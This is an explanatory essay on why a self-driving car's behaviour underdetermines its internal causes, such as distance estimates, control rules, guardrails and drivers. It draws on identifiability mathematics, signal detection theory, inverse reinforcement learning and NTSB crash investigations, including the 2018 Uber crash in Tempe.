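# Inferring what a learned driving system can do from how it drives

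## What lies between a driving system's abilities and its behaviour

Software in a self-driving car converts measurements of the car's surroundings into steering, acceleration and braking. The measurements come from cameras and, on some cars, also from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers once wrote this software by hand but now train much of it on data. The driving system is everything that determines how the car moves: sensors, learned networks, written rules, maps and any remote staff. The driving model is the learned neural network within that system. When the car makes a mistake, investigators and other road users want to know which part of the system was at fault, but they often have little evidence besides the car's motion.

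A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 72 km/h on a dry, straight road might brake far later than a careful driver would and stop with a metre to spare. A witness might post the video and write that the car cannot judge distance. The witness may be right, but the claim is about the system's internal estimate of distance, and the video shows only the result of a long chain of steps, several of which have nothing to do with measuring distance.

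### From the camera image to the brake pedal

A modular system divides the work among components that pass defined quantities to each other. Perception finds a stopped vehicle in the sensor data and outputs an object with a position, a size and a speed. Prediction estimates where that object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the choice into brake pressure. An engineer can print a number from the perception output, such as 84 metres, and compare it with a survey measurement.

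Engineers also write down what the planner does with that number. In TIER IV's *obstacle stop planner refine*, a design document for a modular planner, the gap to a vehicle ahead depends on the free-running distance (the ground the car covers before the brakes bite) and the braking distance. In textbook form, braking for a stopped vehicle has to start at a distance

D = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the car's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration the engineers chose and m the gap to leave at the end. With illustrative values of 20 m/s, half a second, 3 m/s² and 5 metres, D comes to about 82 metres. Perception supplies the distance that the planner compares with D, and the rest is policy and hardware. An estimate that runs 30% too long delays the start of braking to a true distance of 63 metres. So does a perfectly accurate estimate in a car whose engineers set a to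 4.2 m/s², and the two look alike on video.

Written rules can also cancel a response to a correctly measured obstacle. Autoware Foundation's *obstacle cruise planner* describes a planning module in the open-source driving software Autoware that inserts a stop point a set margin short of an obstacle and calculates the deceleration needed to stop there. If that deceleration exceeds a fixed limit, the module cancels the stop, because its designers did not assume sudden emergency braking. The module may therefore not brake for a vehicle that comes into view late, even if its distance is measured correctly, and another part of the system has to respond.

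The distance estimate can also be lost before it reaches the planner. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, notes that object-based systems lose information when they apply a threshold to confidence scores. If the detector gives the stopped vehicle a score just below the threshold, the planner receives neither the object nor its distance.

An end-to-end model is a single network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor input to a planned path or to the controls. Ashok Elluswamy (2025) describes such a design in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk he gave as head of AI at Tesla. He says the car no longer does explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries, and that the network takes in video and outputs the next steering and acceleration. He estimates the input at around two billion tokens (units of data) for a 30-second window and the output at roughly two tokens.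 Nobody writes a braking formula that takes distance as an input, and no layer has to hold a value in metres. Training corrects the network for braking wrongly, whether or not it also corrects errors about distance.

Such a network could brake fairly well without any distance estimate. A vehicle of width W at distance Z fills an angle θ ≈ W/Z in the image, and as the car closes in at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about Wv/Z². Dividing the angle by its growth rate cancels W and leaves Z/v, the time to contact, which is the time until collision at the present closing speed. The network can compute this from the image alone. Alternatively, the network may encode distance across thousands of internal activations, where engineers would need a probe (a small model trained to read out a chosen quantity) to find it. Engineers cannot tell from the car's motion which of these the network does.

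### What else can make the brakes come late

Suppose the distance estimate exists and is accurate. The car can still brake late, for any of these reasons:

- Detection failed even though ranging would have worked. comma, the company behind the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, reports in *openpilot 0.10* that its data filter had been discarding 78% of low-speed frames when it trained the output that reports the car ahead. Cutting this to 52% significantly improved detection of stopped cars, by comma's account.
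- The control rule, meaning the mapping from what the system estimates to braking and steering, calls for late braking. In a learned system this can be a matter of style. Elluswamy treats the choice between braking early and braking late as a human preference that the network picks up in training.
- A guardrail changed the outcome. A guardrail is a rule or separate check that can block, limit or replace the driving model's output; NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes one that engineers can add to any driving software. A cap on deceleration weakens the braking. A check that acts only at the last moment produces late, hard braking after the driving model has done nothing, and then the braking on the video is the guardrail at work.
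- The map was wrong. It may put the stopped vehicle in the next lane, or give too high a speed limit.
- The driver chose a short following gap, a high set speed or a different mode. In openpilot a toggle changes which software controls the speed.
- The driver overrode the system. In many driver-assistance cars a foot on the accelerator suppresses braking, and a foot on the brake can earn the software credit it does not deserve.
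- Remote staff had advised the car on a path, and the car was following the advice.
- The hardware was slow. At 20 m/s each tenth of a second costs two metres. Delay varies from car to car, which is why comma estimates steering lag live while the car drives, and why, as *openpilot 0.11* records, it adds simulated lag and brake errors during training.

Several of these can act at once. A slow brake and a slightly long distance estimate may each be harmless alone.

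### Ability and performance

Psychologists face this problem when they study infants and animals. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when prompted to show that knowledge (its performance). The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but poor motor control can explain this, and they stare measurably longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never speak English, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity.

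In both examples, the researchers looked for a constraint that could hide the ability, worked around it and tested again. Without the second test, any failure could be blamed on a hidden constraint rather than a missing ability. For the car, the equivalent of the floating object is a test that measures how well it judges distance without relying on its braking.

Ability, in the sense that matters for a car, is less demanding than competence. It is what a system can do under suitable conditions, such as estimating distance within a stated error over a stated range. Performance is what the system does on a given occasion, and it depends on the system's abilities and on everything between them and the wheels. A system may therefore drive badly despite having the relevant ability. It may also appear to have an ability it lacks, since a car may stop in good time because of a guardrail or its driver.

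One of Firestone's arguments does not carry over to crash investigations. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. He considers this difference fairly superficial, because researchers got networks to rely on shape by retraining them on images with misleading textures. That is reasonable if the question is how deeply machine vision differs from human vision. But crash investigators need to know what the car could do with the weights it had that day, and retraining shows only what the same architecture could learn from other data, which is relevant to the next release.

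"It cannot judge distance" is also too vague to test. Every estimate has some error, and a car that follows traffic for an hour without touching anything must be responding to something that varies with distance. A testable claim would be that the system estimates the distance to a stationary passenger car to within 10%, between 20 and 120 metres, in daylight on a dry, level road, in 95 trials out of 100. Each of these details can change the result. Andrew Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on rival sensor designs, argues that camera-based depth estimation works well only in ideal conditions and does poorly at long range and in poor visibility. If so, a test at 30 metres at noon would miss the deficit, and a failure at 150 metres in fog would be weak evidence about performance in ordinary traffic.

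How much error is tolerable depends on the control rule. With the values used above, a car whose estimate runs 10% long has to brake at 3.4 m/s² instead of 3 to keep its five-metre gap, a difference passengers would barely notice. If the estimate is 30% long, the car has to brake at 4.2 m/s²; Elluswamy calls roughly 4 m/s² "not a light amount of braking". If the estimate is double the true distance, the car needs 7.7 m/s², close to what tyres can deliver on a dry road. A 30% error would matter less in a car set to start braking early.

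### What is inside current commercial systems

Waymo and Tesla both train their driving models end to end, so the usual contrast between a modular Waymo and an end-to-end Tesla is out of date. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second that interprets unusual scenes with a vision-language model, and a decoder that uses both to generate the car's path. Training corrections run through the whole model. At Tesla they also run "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Elluswamy, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says that "end-to-end" describes how a model is trained and doesn't specify its architecture.

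Waymo's model keeps explicit objects, and with lidar the system can place them precisely. But the decoder also receives learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. An engineer who finds the right distance in the object list has therefore not shown that the path depended on it. A separate onboard layer also uses the objects to validate each path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is also AI-based and checks paths against physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo does not describe in either post what the car does after the layer rejects a path, which matters to anyone trying to explain an abrupt stop.

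Besides control actions, Tesla's network can output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, but Elluswamy says these are auxiliary and only the control actions matter in the car. Software from comma predicts lane lines and the car ahead, but according to *openpilot 0.11* the end-to-end policy uses neither. These predictions are for the display, except that a fallback relies on the one for the car ahead.

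| System | Explicit distance to the vehicle ahead? | Its part in braking | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware planner | Yes | Enters a written rule | Autoware Foundation |
| Waymo | Yes, through explicit objects | Reaches the decoder next to learned embeddings; supports the validation layer | Waymo |
| Tesla | As an auxiliary output | Not established | Elluswamy |
| openpilot, Chill mode | Yes | Enters a classical rule for following the car ahead | *openpilot 0.10* |
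| openpilot, Experimental mode | Yes, mainly for display | Fallback only | *openpilot 0.11* |

Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, which have products to sell. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned of the risks of single end-to-end systems, which his competitors build. Elluswamy (2026) defended such systems in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk in which he also advised the audience to buy a Tesla. Still, a company's statement about its own architecture is better evidence than an outsider's guess, and the guesses circulate just as widely. The reporter at Understanding AI makes clear when he is guessing. He suspects that Waymo encodes objects much as one of its 2024 research papers does, and he wonders whether Tesla and the British company Wayve play down the modular parts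 of their systems. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which he could find no details.

Sources differ on whether Tesla's driving network uses radar, which measures distance directly. Miller writes that Tesla quietly put radar back into its cars in late 2023 and fed it to the network. If so, this would change what can be inferred about Tesla's cameras from a late stop. Elluswamy's 2026 list of inputs includes camera video, maps, navigation, the car's own motion, audio and "whatever sensor data", but doesn't mention radar. An investigator would have to find out whether the particular car uses it. Elluswamy's 2025 talk also describes no written guardrail between the network and the wheels, though Tesla may still have one.

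### What three investigators can see

A bystander with a video can measure a car's performance, using lane markings and vehicle lengths as a scale to work out its speed, where it began to slow and how hard it braked. The video rarely shows whether the automation was on, which mode the driver had chosen or where the driver's feet were, and it cannot show the system's distance estimates.

A regulator with logs can examine each stage between the system's abilities and its behaviour separately. If the software requested braking at 80 metres and brake pressure rose at 60, the fault lies after the planner. If the accelerator was pressed throughout, the driver is the most likely cause. How many stages the regulator can separate depends on what the manufacturer chose to record. A modular system can log the distance its planner used, while an end-to-end model may have only an auxiliary output to log,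 or nothing.

A developer with the network's weights can rerun a failure. Elluswamy describes a case in which a Tesla came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the human driver intervened. Engineers replayed the clip in a learned simulator with newer software, and the car left more room. The replay shows that the behaviour changed, but not which internal quantity had been wrong. He also says that when a car parks too close to another, engineers can inspect the 3D reconstruction and find that the model "didn't understand the geometry correctly". A bad reconstruction is a plausible cause of a bad manoeuvre, but the network produces both, and one need not have caused the other. To test whether it did, the developer has to alter the internal state and see whether the planned path changes.

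Tesla's engineers can investigate why its end-to-end system brakes by rerunning the network and interfering with it. Miller's claim that "there is no way to tell" is therefore too strong for them, though about right for a bystander. Even outsiders can do some of this with openpilot, because its developer, comma, publishes the software.

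## Why the same failure fits several internal causes

A car that overestimates distances and a car whose rule calls for late braking can start braking at the same point at every speed. A simplified version of the braking rule in the previous section, without the gap left at the end, is enough to show it. When the true distance to an obstacle is d, let the car's estimate be kd. Perfect estimates have k = 1, and k = 1.25 means that the car takes everything to be 25% farther away than it is. The car brakes when

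kd < vT + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, T a reaction allowance and b the deceleration the engineers planned for. Dividing by k gives the true distance at which braking starts:

d = v(T/k) + v²/(2bk).

A car with faulty perception and a cautious rule (k = 1.25, T = 1.5 s, b = 4 m/s²) has T/k = 1.2 s and bk = 5 m/s². A car with perfect estimates and a bolder rule (k = 1, T = 1.2 s, b = 5 m/s²) has the same two values, so both cars start braking 64 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and 22 metres from it at 10 m/s.

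| k | T (s) | b (m/s²) | Braking starts at 10 m/s | at 20 m/s | at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 6.25 | 22 m | 64 m | 126 m |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 22 m | 64 m | 126 m |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 22 m | 64 m | 126 m |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 22 m | 64 m | 126 m |

An observer who measures the starting point at two speeds can solve for T/k and bk. Measuring at a third speed only confirms them. These two combinations are identifiable, meaning the observations fix each to one value, but k, T and b individually are not. Common sense narrows the possible range of k a little. If nobody would plan for a deceleration of less than 2.5 m/s², or more than 7.7 m/s², which is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road, k lies between 0.65 and 2. That range still includes cars that greatly overestimate distance and cars that greatly underestimate it.

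The ambiguity is greater in a learned system, because its braking rule need not have this textbook form. Suppose the system estimates distance as f(d), where f is any function that increases with the true distance d, and the car brakes when f(d) drops below a limit g(v) that depends on its speed v. Braking then starts at the distance h(v) for which f(h(v)) = g(v). A system with any other increasing function F and the limit F(h(v)) would start braking at the same distance. An observer can therefore learn h from how the car drives, but can't tell how much of it comes from perception and how much from control.

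How hard the car brakes afterwards is another clue, if the observer knows how the software sets the braking. If each car applies its planned deceleration, an accelerometer would read 4 m/s² in one and 5 m/s² in the other, and the observer could calculate k. But if a separate controller sets the brake pressure with its own gain, the reading also depends on that gain, which is another unknown.

### Following another car for longer

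An hour in traffic might reveal more than a single stop. *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) examines whether driving data can determine the parameters of four standard models of how one vehicle follows another. Perfect data would determine the parameters of all four from almost any starting conditions (structural identifiability), but data from a particular drive did not always do so (practical identifiability).

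One of the four, which researchers often use to describe adaptive cruise control, sets the follower's acceleration to

c₁(s − τv) + c₂(u − v),

where s is the gap, v the follower's speed, u the leader's speed, τ the preferred time gap, and c₁ and c₂ are gains. When the follower sits at its preferred gap behind a car at constant speed, both brackets are zero and the drive reveals nothing about either gain. A leader that changes speed usually cures this, though not always. For a drive that began 72.7 metres behind the leader at 32.5 m/s, Wang and colleagues found that gains of c₁ = 1 and c₁ = 0.001 gave the same trajectory even though the leader's speed varied. With the values of τ and c₂ in that example, the first bracket starts at zero and stays there, so its gain never has any effect. Once they allowed for measurement error, they found distinct parameters that gave nearly the same trajectory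 in all four models. A close fit to the data therefore does not show that the fitted values are the right ones.

These models use the true gap. If the follower instead estimates the gap s as ks, the first term becomes c₁(ks − τv), which equals c₁k(s − (τ/k)v). A car with k = 1.25 and a preferred time gap of 1.5 s therefore follows exactly like a car with perfect estimates, a preferred time gap of 1.2 s and a gain 25% higher. No manoeuvre by the leader can distinguish the two cars. Similarly, a proportional error in the closing speed would look like a different value of c₂.

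### Missing an obstacle, or wanting more evidence

A car that does not brake for an obstacle may have failed to distinguish it from a harmless shadow, or it may have registered a likely obstacle but required more certainty before braking. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Beyond detection rate* describes the simplest version, in which the evidence on each occasion falls on a single scale, with one distribution for occasions with a signal and another for occasions with only noise. Here, obstacles are the signal and shadows are the noise. Sensitivity is how well the car tells obstacles from shadows, regardless of how readily it brakes. The decision threshold is the amount of evidence it requires before braking.

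With two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of obstacles for which the car brakes, F is the share of shadows for which it brakes, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A car that brakes for 84% of obstacles and 16% of shadows has d′ ≈ 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2. A car that brakes for 50% of obstacles and 2.3% of shadows has d′ ≈ 0 + 2.0, which is also about 2. The second car distinguishes obstacles from shadows as well as the first, but it misses half the obstacles because its threshold for braking is one standard deviation higher. A third car that brakes for 50% of obstacles and 16% of shadows has a sensitivity of only about 1, but it also misses half the obstacles, so we can't distinguish it from the second car by miss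 rate alone.

A high threshold can be a deliberate choice. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust the threshold to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. Suppose each car meets 1,000 shadows for every real obstacle. The first car brakes for about 160 of the shadows and the second for 23, and each false stop annoys the passengers and may cause a rear-end collision. An obstacle is about 7.4 times as likely as a shadow to produce evidence exactly at the second car's threshold, but because shadows are 1,000 times as common, such evidence comes from a shadow about 135 times as often as from an obstacle. That threshold is therefore best if missing an obstacle is about 135 times as bad as braking for a shadow. The first car's threshold is best if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks the second car is dangerous may be objecting to a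 value judgement in its design rather than to its perception.

Evidence usually strengthens as the car approaches, so a high threshold can also delay braking without preventing it. A late stop can therefore result from a high threshold, as well as from the distance error or the bolder rule.

*An analysis of the adolescents' hazard perception when crossing road* uses this method to calculate a sensitivity and a decision criterion for school pupils who judge from videos whether to cross. F, the false-alarm rate, is harder to find for cars. Crash reports and online videos supply misses, but hardly anyone counts the shadows a car rightly ignored. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle and shadow curves are equally wide. If the obstacle curve were one and a half times as wide as the shadow curve, and centred two shadow standard deviations above it, the same system would have a calculated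 sensitivity of 1.67 at the first car's threshold and 2.0 at the second's. An analyst would then report a difference in sensitivity when only the threshold had changed. Testing the same system at several thresholds would expose the error, but an outsider can rarely change the threshold.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about people. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer tries to recover both from the actions alone.

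Their first theorem states that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed actions. For example, a driver who stops safely at every red light may want to stop and plan well, or he may want to crash but always choose the worst action for that purpose. More footage does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

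The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Three useless explanations turn out to be nearly as short as any explanation can be:

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner just produces the observed actions.
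- The reward function gives a point for each observed action, and the planner greedily collects points.
- The reward function deducts a point for each observed action, and the planner greedily does whatever scores worst.

Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program that describes it. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the explanation that a person wants something over the explanation that they want its exact opposite.

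All this requires a "reasonable" programming language, one in which short programs can do things like reverse a sign or pick the highest score. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be the shortest by definition. The argument also depends on the sensible explanation being longer than the useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. They point out that a sensible explanation must specify the strength of every human bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

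The conjecture faces two objections. First, a sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since human behaviour is complicated too. Second, the same argument may imply that simplicity is no guide in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could use a useless pair, such as laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event in history. Neither objection rules out the sign-reversed explanation, because any preference for the original would rest on a tiny difference in length that depends on the language.

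People do read one another's goals with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how well they plan, which they call normative assumptions, and that nobody can derive these from behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions will suffice. Skalse and Abate (2024) review later work on how good the assumptions have to be in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data as a separate step and met significant practical difficulties. In a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, they add, a wrong model of the planner led to large errors about the reward, which shrank as the model improved. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options the agent had can be catastrophic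 for the inference. The equivalent mistake with a car would be to infer that a system prefers gentle stops when its guardrail did not allow harder ones.

### How much of this applies to a car

An estimator and a control rule combine to produce braking much as a reward function and a planner combine to produce actions, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The first of the useless explanations is a mathematical curiosity when applied to a person, but in engineering it describes a real kind of system, an end-to-end model that brakes at the right moment without any distance estimate.

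Distance, unlike a goal, has a true value that can be measured. If a surveyor measures 64 metres, an estimate of 80 metres is wrong whatever anyone thinks about rationality. Engineers can also open the car, replace a component or read a log, whereas the theorem is about observers who see only behaviour. The theorem supports the conclusion that an investigator always needs an assumption from outside the behaviour. With a car, that assumption is often an engineering fact that someone can check, so the theorem does not imply that the cause of a car's mistake is unknowable.

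Behaviour also rules out some estimators. If a car reliably starts braking at 64 metres, whatever the obstacle and the scenery, its estimator's output must differ between 64 metres and 80, because otherwise no braking rule could distinguish the two. So it is far easier to show from behaviour that the system has some information about distance than to measure the size of an error.

### What breaks the tie

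The most direct remedy is to change something known to affect only one of the causes. Suppose one step of the car's following-distance setting is documented to add 0.5 s to T and change nothing else. At 20 m/s, the start of braking moves by 20 × 0.5/k metres. It moves 10 metres, from 64 to 74, for the car with perfect estimates, and 8 metres, from 64 to 72, for the car with k = 1.25, so two cars that behaved identically now differ by two metres. If the documentation doesn't give the size of the step, the experiment shows only that the setting affects when the car brakes, and k stays unknown.

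Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, studied a similar case in human movement. A person who keeps undershooting a target may believe that targets tend to be near, or may be avoiding a greater penalty for overshooting. In 100 simulated data sets, fixing either the belief or the penalty at its true value improved the estimate of the other. They then simulated an experiment that varied how clearly the person could see the target. Prior beliefs influence perception more when the view is poor, while the penalties stay the same. With 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity, they could estimate both the belief and a penalty for effort with good precision. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

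A test in dim light could do the same for a car, but only if the control rule stayed the same in dim light. If the system switched to a rule that leaves a longer gap in poor visibility, the comparison would be invalid.

Assuming a particular form for the model can also single out one cause, but it can be the wrong cause if the assumption is wrong. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, simulated an agent that could judge its position well only near a light. It went to the light before heading for its target, as an agent that liked light might also do. Their method correctly attributed the detour to uncertain perception. A standard method that did not model perceptual uncertainty fitted the same 100 journeys by wrongly inferring that the agent preferred that part of the room.

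The test favoured the method because the simulated agent fitted its assumptions. The main tasks had only four unknown parameters, and the researchers expect ambiguity to grow as parameters are added. A driving network has millions or billions of weights and no agreed list of costs. If an analyst fits a car's braking with a model that assumes the car estimates distance perfectly, the analyst will always attribute a failure to the control rule.

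Comparing several behaviours that rely on the same distance estimate can also help separate the causes. Suppose a car's documentation gives a stopping gap of 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. If the car overestimates distances by a factor of k = 1.25, it stops at 4 metres because it estimates that gap as 5. If it also brakes late and follows too closely, each by an amount that fits the same factor, one distance error explains all three behaviours, whereas three separate rule choices would fit that factor only by coincidence. This argument depends on the behaviours sharing an estimate with the same error, which they may not. Parking may use different sensors from motorway driving, the error at 4 metres may differ from the error at 60, and two manoeuvres in an end-to-end model need not use the same internal estimate.

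A wrong diagnosis also harms other behaviours. Suppose engineers want the car with perfect estimates to brake sooner, wrongly conclude that its estimates run 25% long, and scale them down to compensate. The car now starts braking from 20 m/s at 80 metres instead of 64, so the repair seems to work. But the car also estimates a 5-metre gap as 4 metres, and every other manoeuvre that uses the estimate has changed too.

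The remaining option is direct access to the system's internal values. If a log contains the distance the planner used, an investigator can compare it with a survey and calculate k. Even one measurement partway along the chain can help. For example, novice human drivers respond late to hazards on video, but according to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies found no significant difference in how soon novices and experienced drivers saw the hazard. The novices took longer to respond after seeing it. With only the response times, researchers could easily have trained novices to look for hazards when they needed help in judging them.

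### What a success or a failure is worth

A late stop might come from a fault at any step between sensing and braking, but a good stop requires every step to work or something else to compensate. Repeated success in a well-controlled test can therefore establish that the system has an ability, while a failure may only mean that a step unrelated to that ability failed.

A driving system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A car that brakes at every shadow and every obstacle will pass any test made up only of obstacles, even though it can't tell the two apart. A system may also have learned a shortcut, such as braking wherever other cars' brake lights are on. Large safety margins hide errors too, because a car that starts braking very early will stop comfortably even if it overestimates the distance by 25%.

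*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar effect in the study of goals. In one of its examples, a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever reward it prefers, so its choice reveals nothing about its preference. An over-optimistic agent reveals its preference by risking the hole to reach the larger reward. A car's behaviour near its limits is informative for the same reason. A failure at 100 metres but not at 60, or in dim light but not at noon, can reveal more about the cause than many easy successes.

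Failures mislead mostly because they are a selected sample of the system's driving. If a fleet makes ten million stops and mishandles one in 100,000, there will be 100 failures to film. All 100 videos can be genuine and still show nothing about the other 9,999,900 stops. Repeated failures don't identify the cause either, because a badly chosen control rule fails as regularly as a bad distance estimate. A failure starts to count as evidence against an ability once the investigator has shown that the conditions were suitable, that the system was in control of the car and that the other parts of the system were working.

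## Finding out what was in control and what the records show

Investigators can use records from the car and its operator to rule out most other possible causes of a failure before they test a theory about distance estimation. The checklist below starts with the answers most likely to end an inquiry early.

| What to establish | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether automation was on, and in which mode | Vehicle log; a similar car tried at the same place | If it was off, the event says nothing about the driving model |
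| What the driver did with the pedals and wheel | Vehicle log, crash recorder, cabin video | The driver may have overridden the software, or rescued it |
| The software version on that car that day | The manufacturer's release records | A test of another version may be a test of different behaviour |
| What the map contained at that spot | The map version in use, compared with a survey | A missing kerb can make an obstacle look like open road |
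| Whether remote staff were involved | Time-stamped questions and replies | A person may have supplied the decisive fact |
| Which guardrails and backup brakes were active | Settings and intervention logs | One of them may have delayed, weakened or caused the braking |
| Whether the hardware was working | Fault codes, timing of messages between computers | A sound model can give bad outputs on a faulty computer |
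| What the software detected, predicted, planned and commanded | Vehicle log, playback of sensor data | The first wrong entry shows where to look next |

### Whether the software was driving

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires the driver's constant attention. Judged only by his account, the crash looks like a gross failure of the software's perception or planning.

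The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator, recovered the car's electronic data. In its preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB confirmed that the driver had engaged the software but said he then overrode it. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 113 km/h in a 48 km/h zone. The driver's statement is compatible with the data, which is why the checklist treats pedal use separately from whether the automation was on.

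The pedal record has limits too, because it can't distinguish a deliberate press from a collapse. The driver said that he "passed out", according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The record also doesn't settle whether a car with this software should have a guardrail against full acceleration on a residential street. But it does show that the driver overrode the software, so the crash isn't evidence about whether Tesla's driving model can recognise a house.

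Investigators can sometimes check the same point without the manufacturer's log. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S hit a tree near Spring, Texas, and both occupants died. Responders found neither of them in the driver's seat, so many people suspected Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system. Autopilot needs both a speed-control function and a steering function. NTSB (2021) reported that investigators took a similar car to the site and could engage the speed function, but the steering function was not available on that part of the road.

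That test is reliable only if the two cars match, since a different software version might behave differently. But the final report agreed with the test. Engadget's *NTSB: Autopilot was not a factor in fatal Tesla Model S crash* reports that the data Tesla supplied showed no use of Autopilot while that owner had the car. Security footage also showed the two men in the front seats as they set off. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

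### From detection to impact in Tempe

If the software was driving, a detailed log can show which of its stages went wrong first. The fullest public example is from Tempe, Arizona, where a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator behind the wheel.

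NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software version and describes what the software computed from 5.6 seconds before impact, when radar first detected the pedestrian. The table's distances are calculated from the recorded speeds, and its last column gives the steady deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Software's classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
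|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | 102 m | Other | Stationary; outside the car's path | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | 2.7 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | 4.1 m/s² |
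| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | 6.9 m/s² |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough for gentle braking and tracked her until the crash, but it was wrong about where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its classification. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary.

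Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it stopped using her past positions and so had no history of her movement. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict their paths from their observed velocity, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

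At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the obstacle. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed its planned braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It now began this "action suppression", which Uber said it had introduced because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits. By design, it then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

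Braking during that lost second would not have prevented the crash. With 1.2 seconds left, the car needed to brake at 8.4 m/s² to stop in time, which was more than its limit. At the permitted jerk, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking to the limits from 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Such reductions could matter a great deal to a pedestrian, but the car could have stopped short of her only if the software had predicted her path earlier.

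The log also shows that the car slowed from 45 to 40 mph in the last few seconds for a planned right turn at the next junction. On video, this could be mistaken for a weak reaction to the pedestrian.

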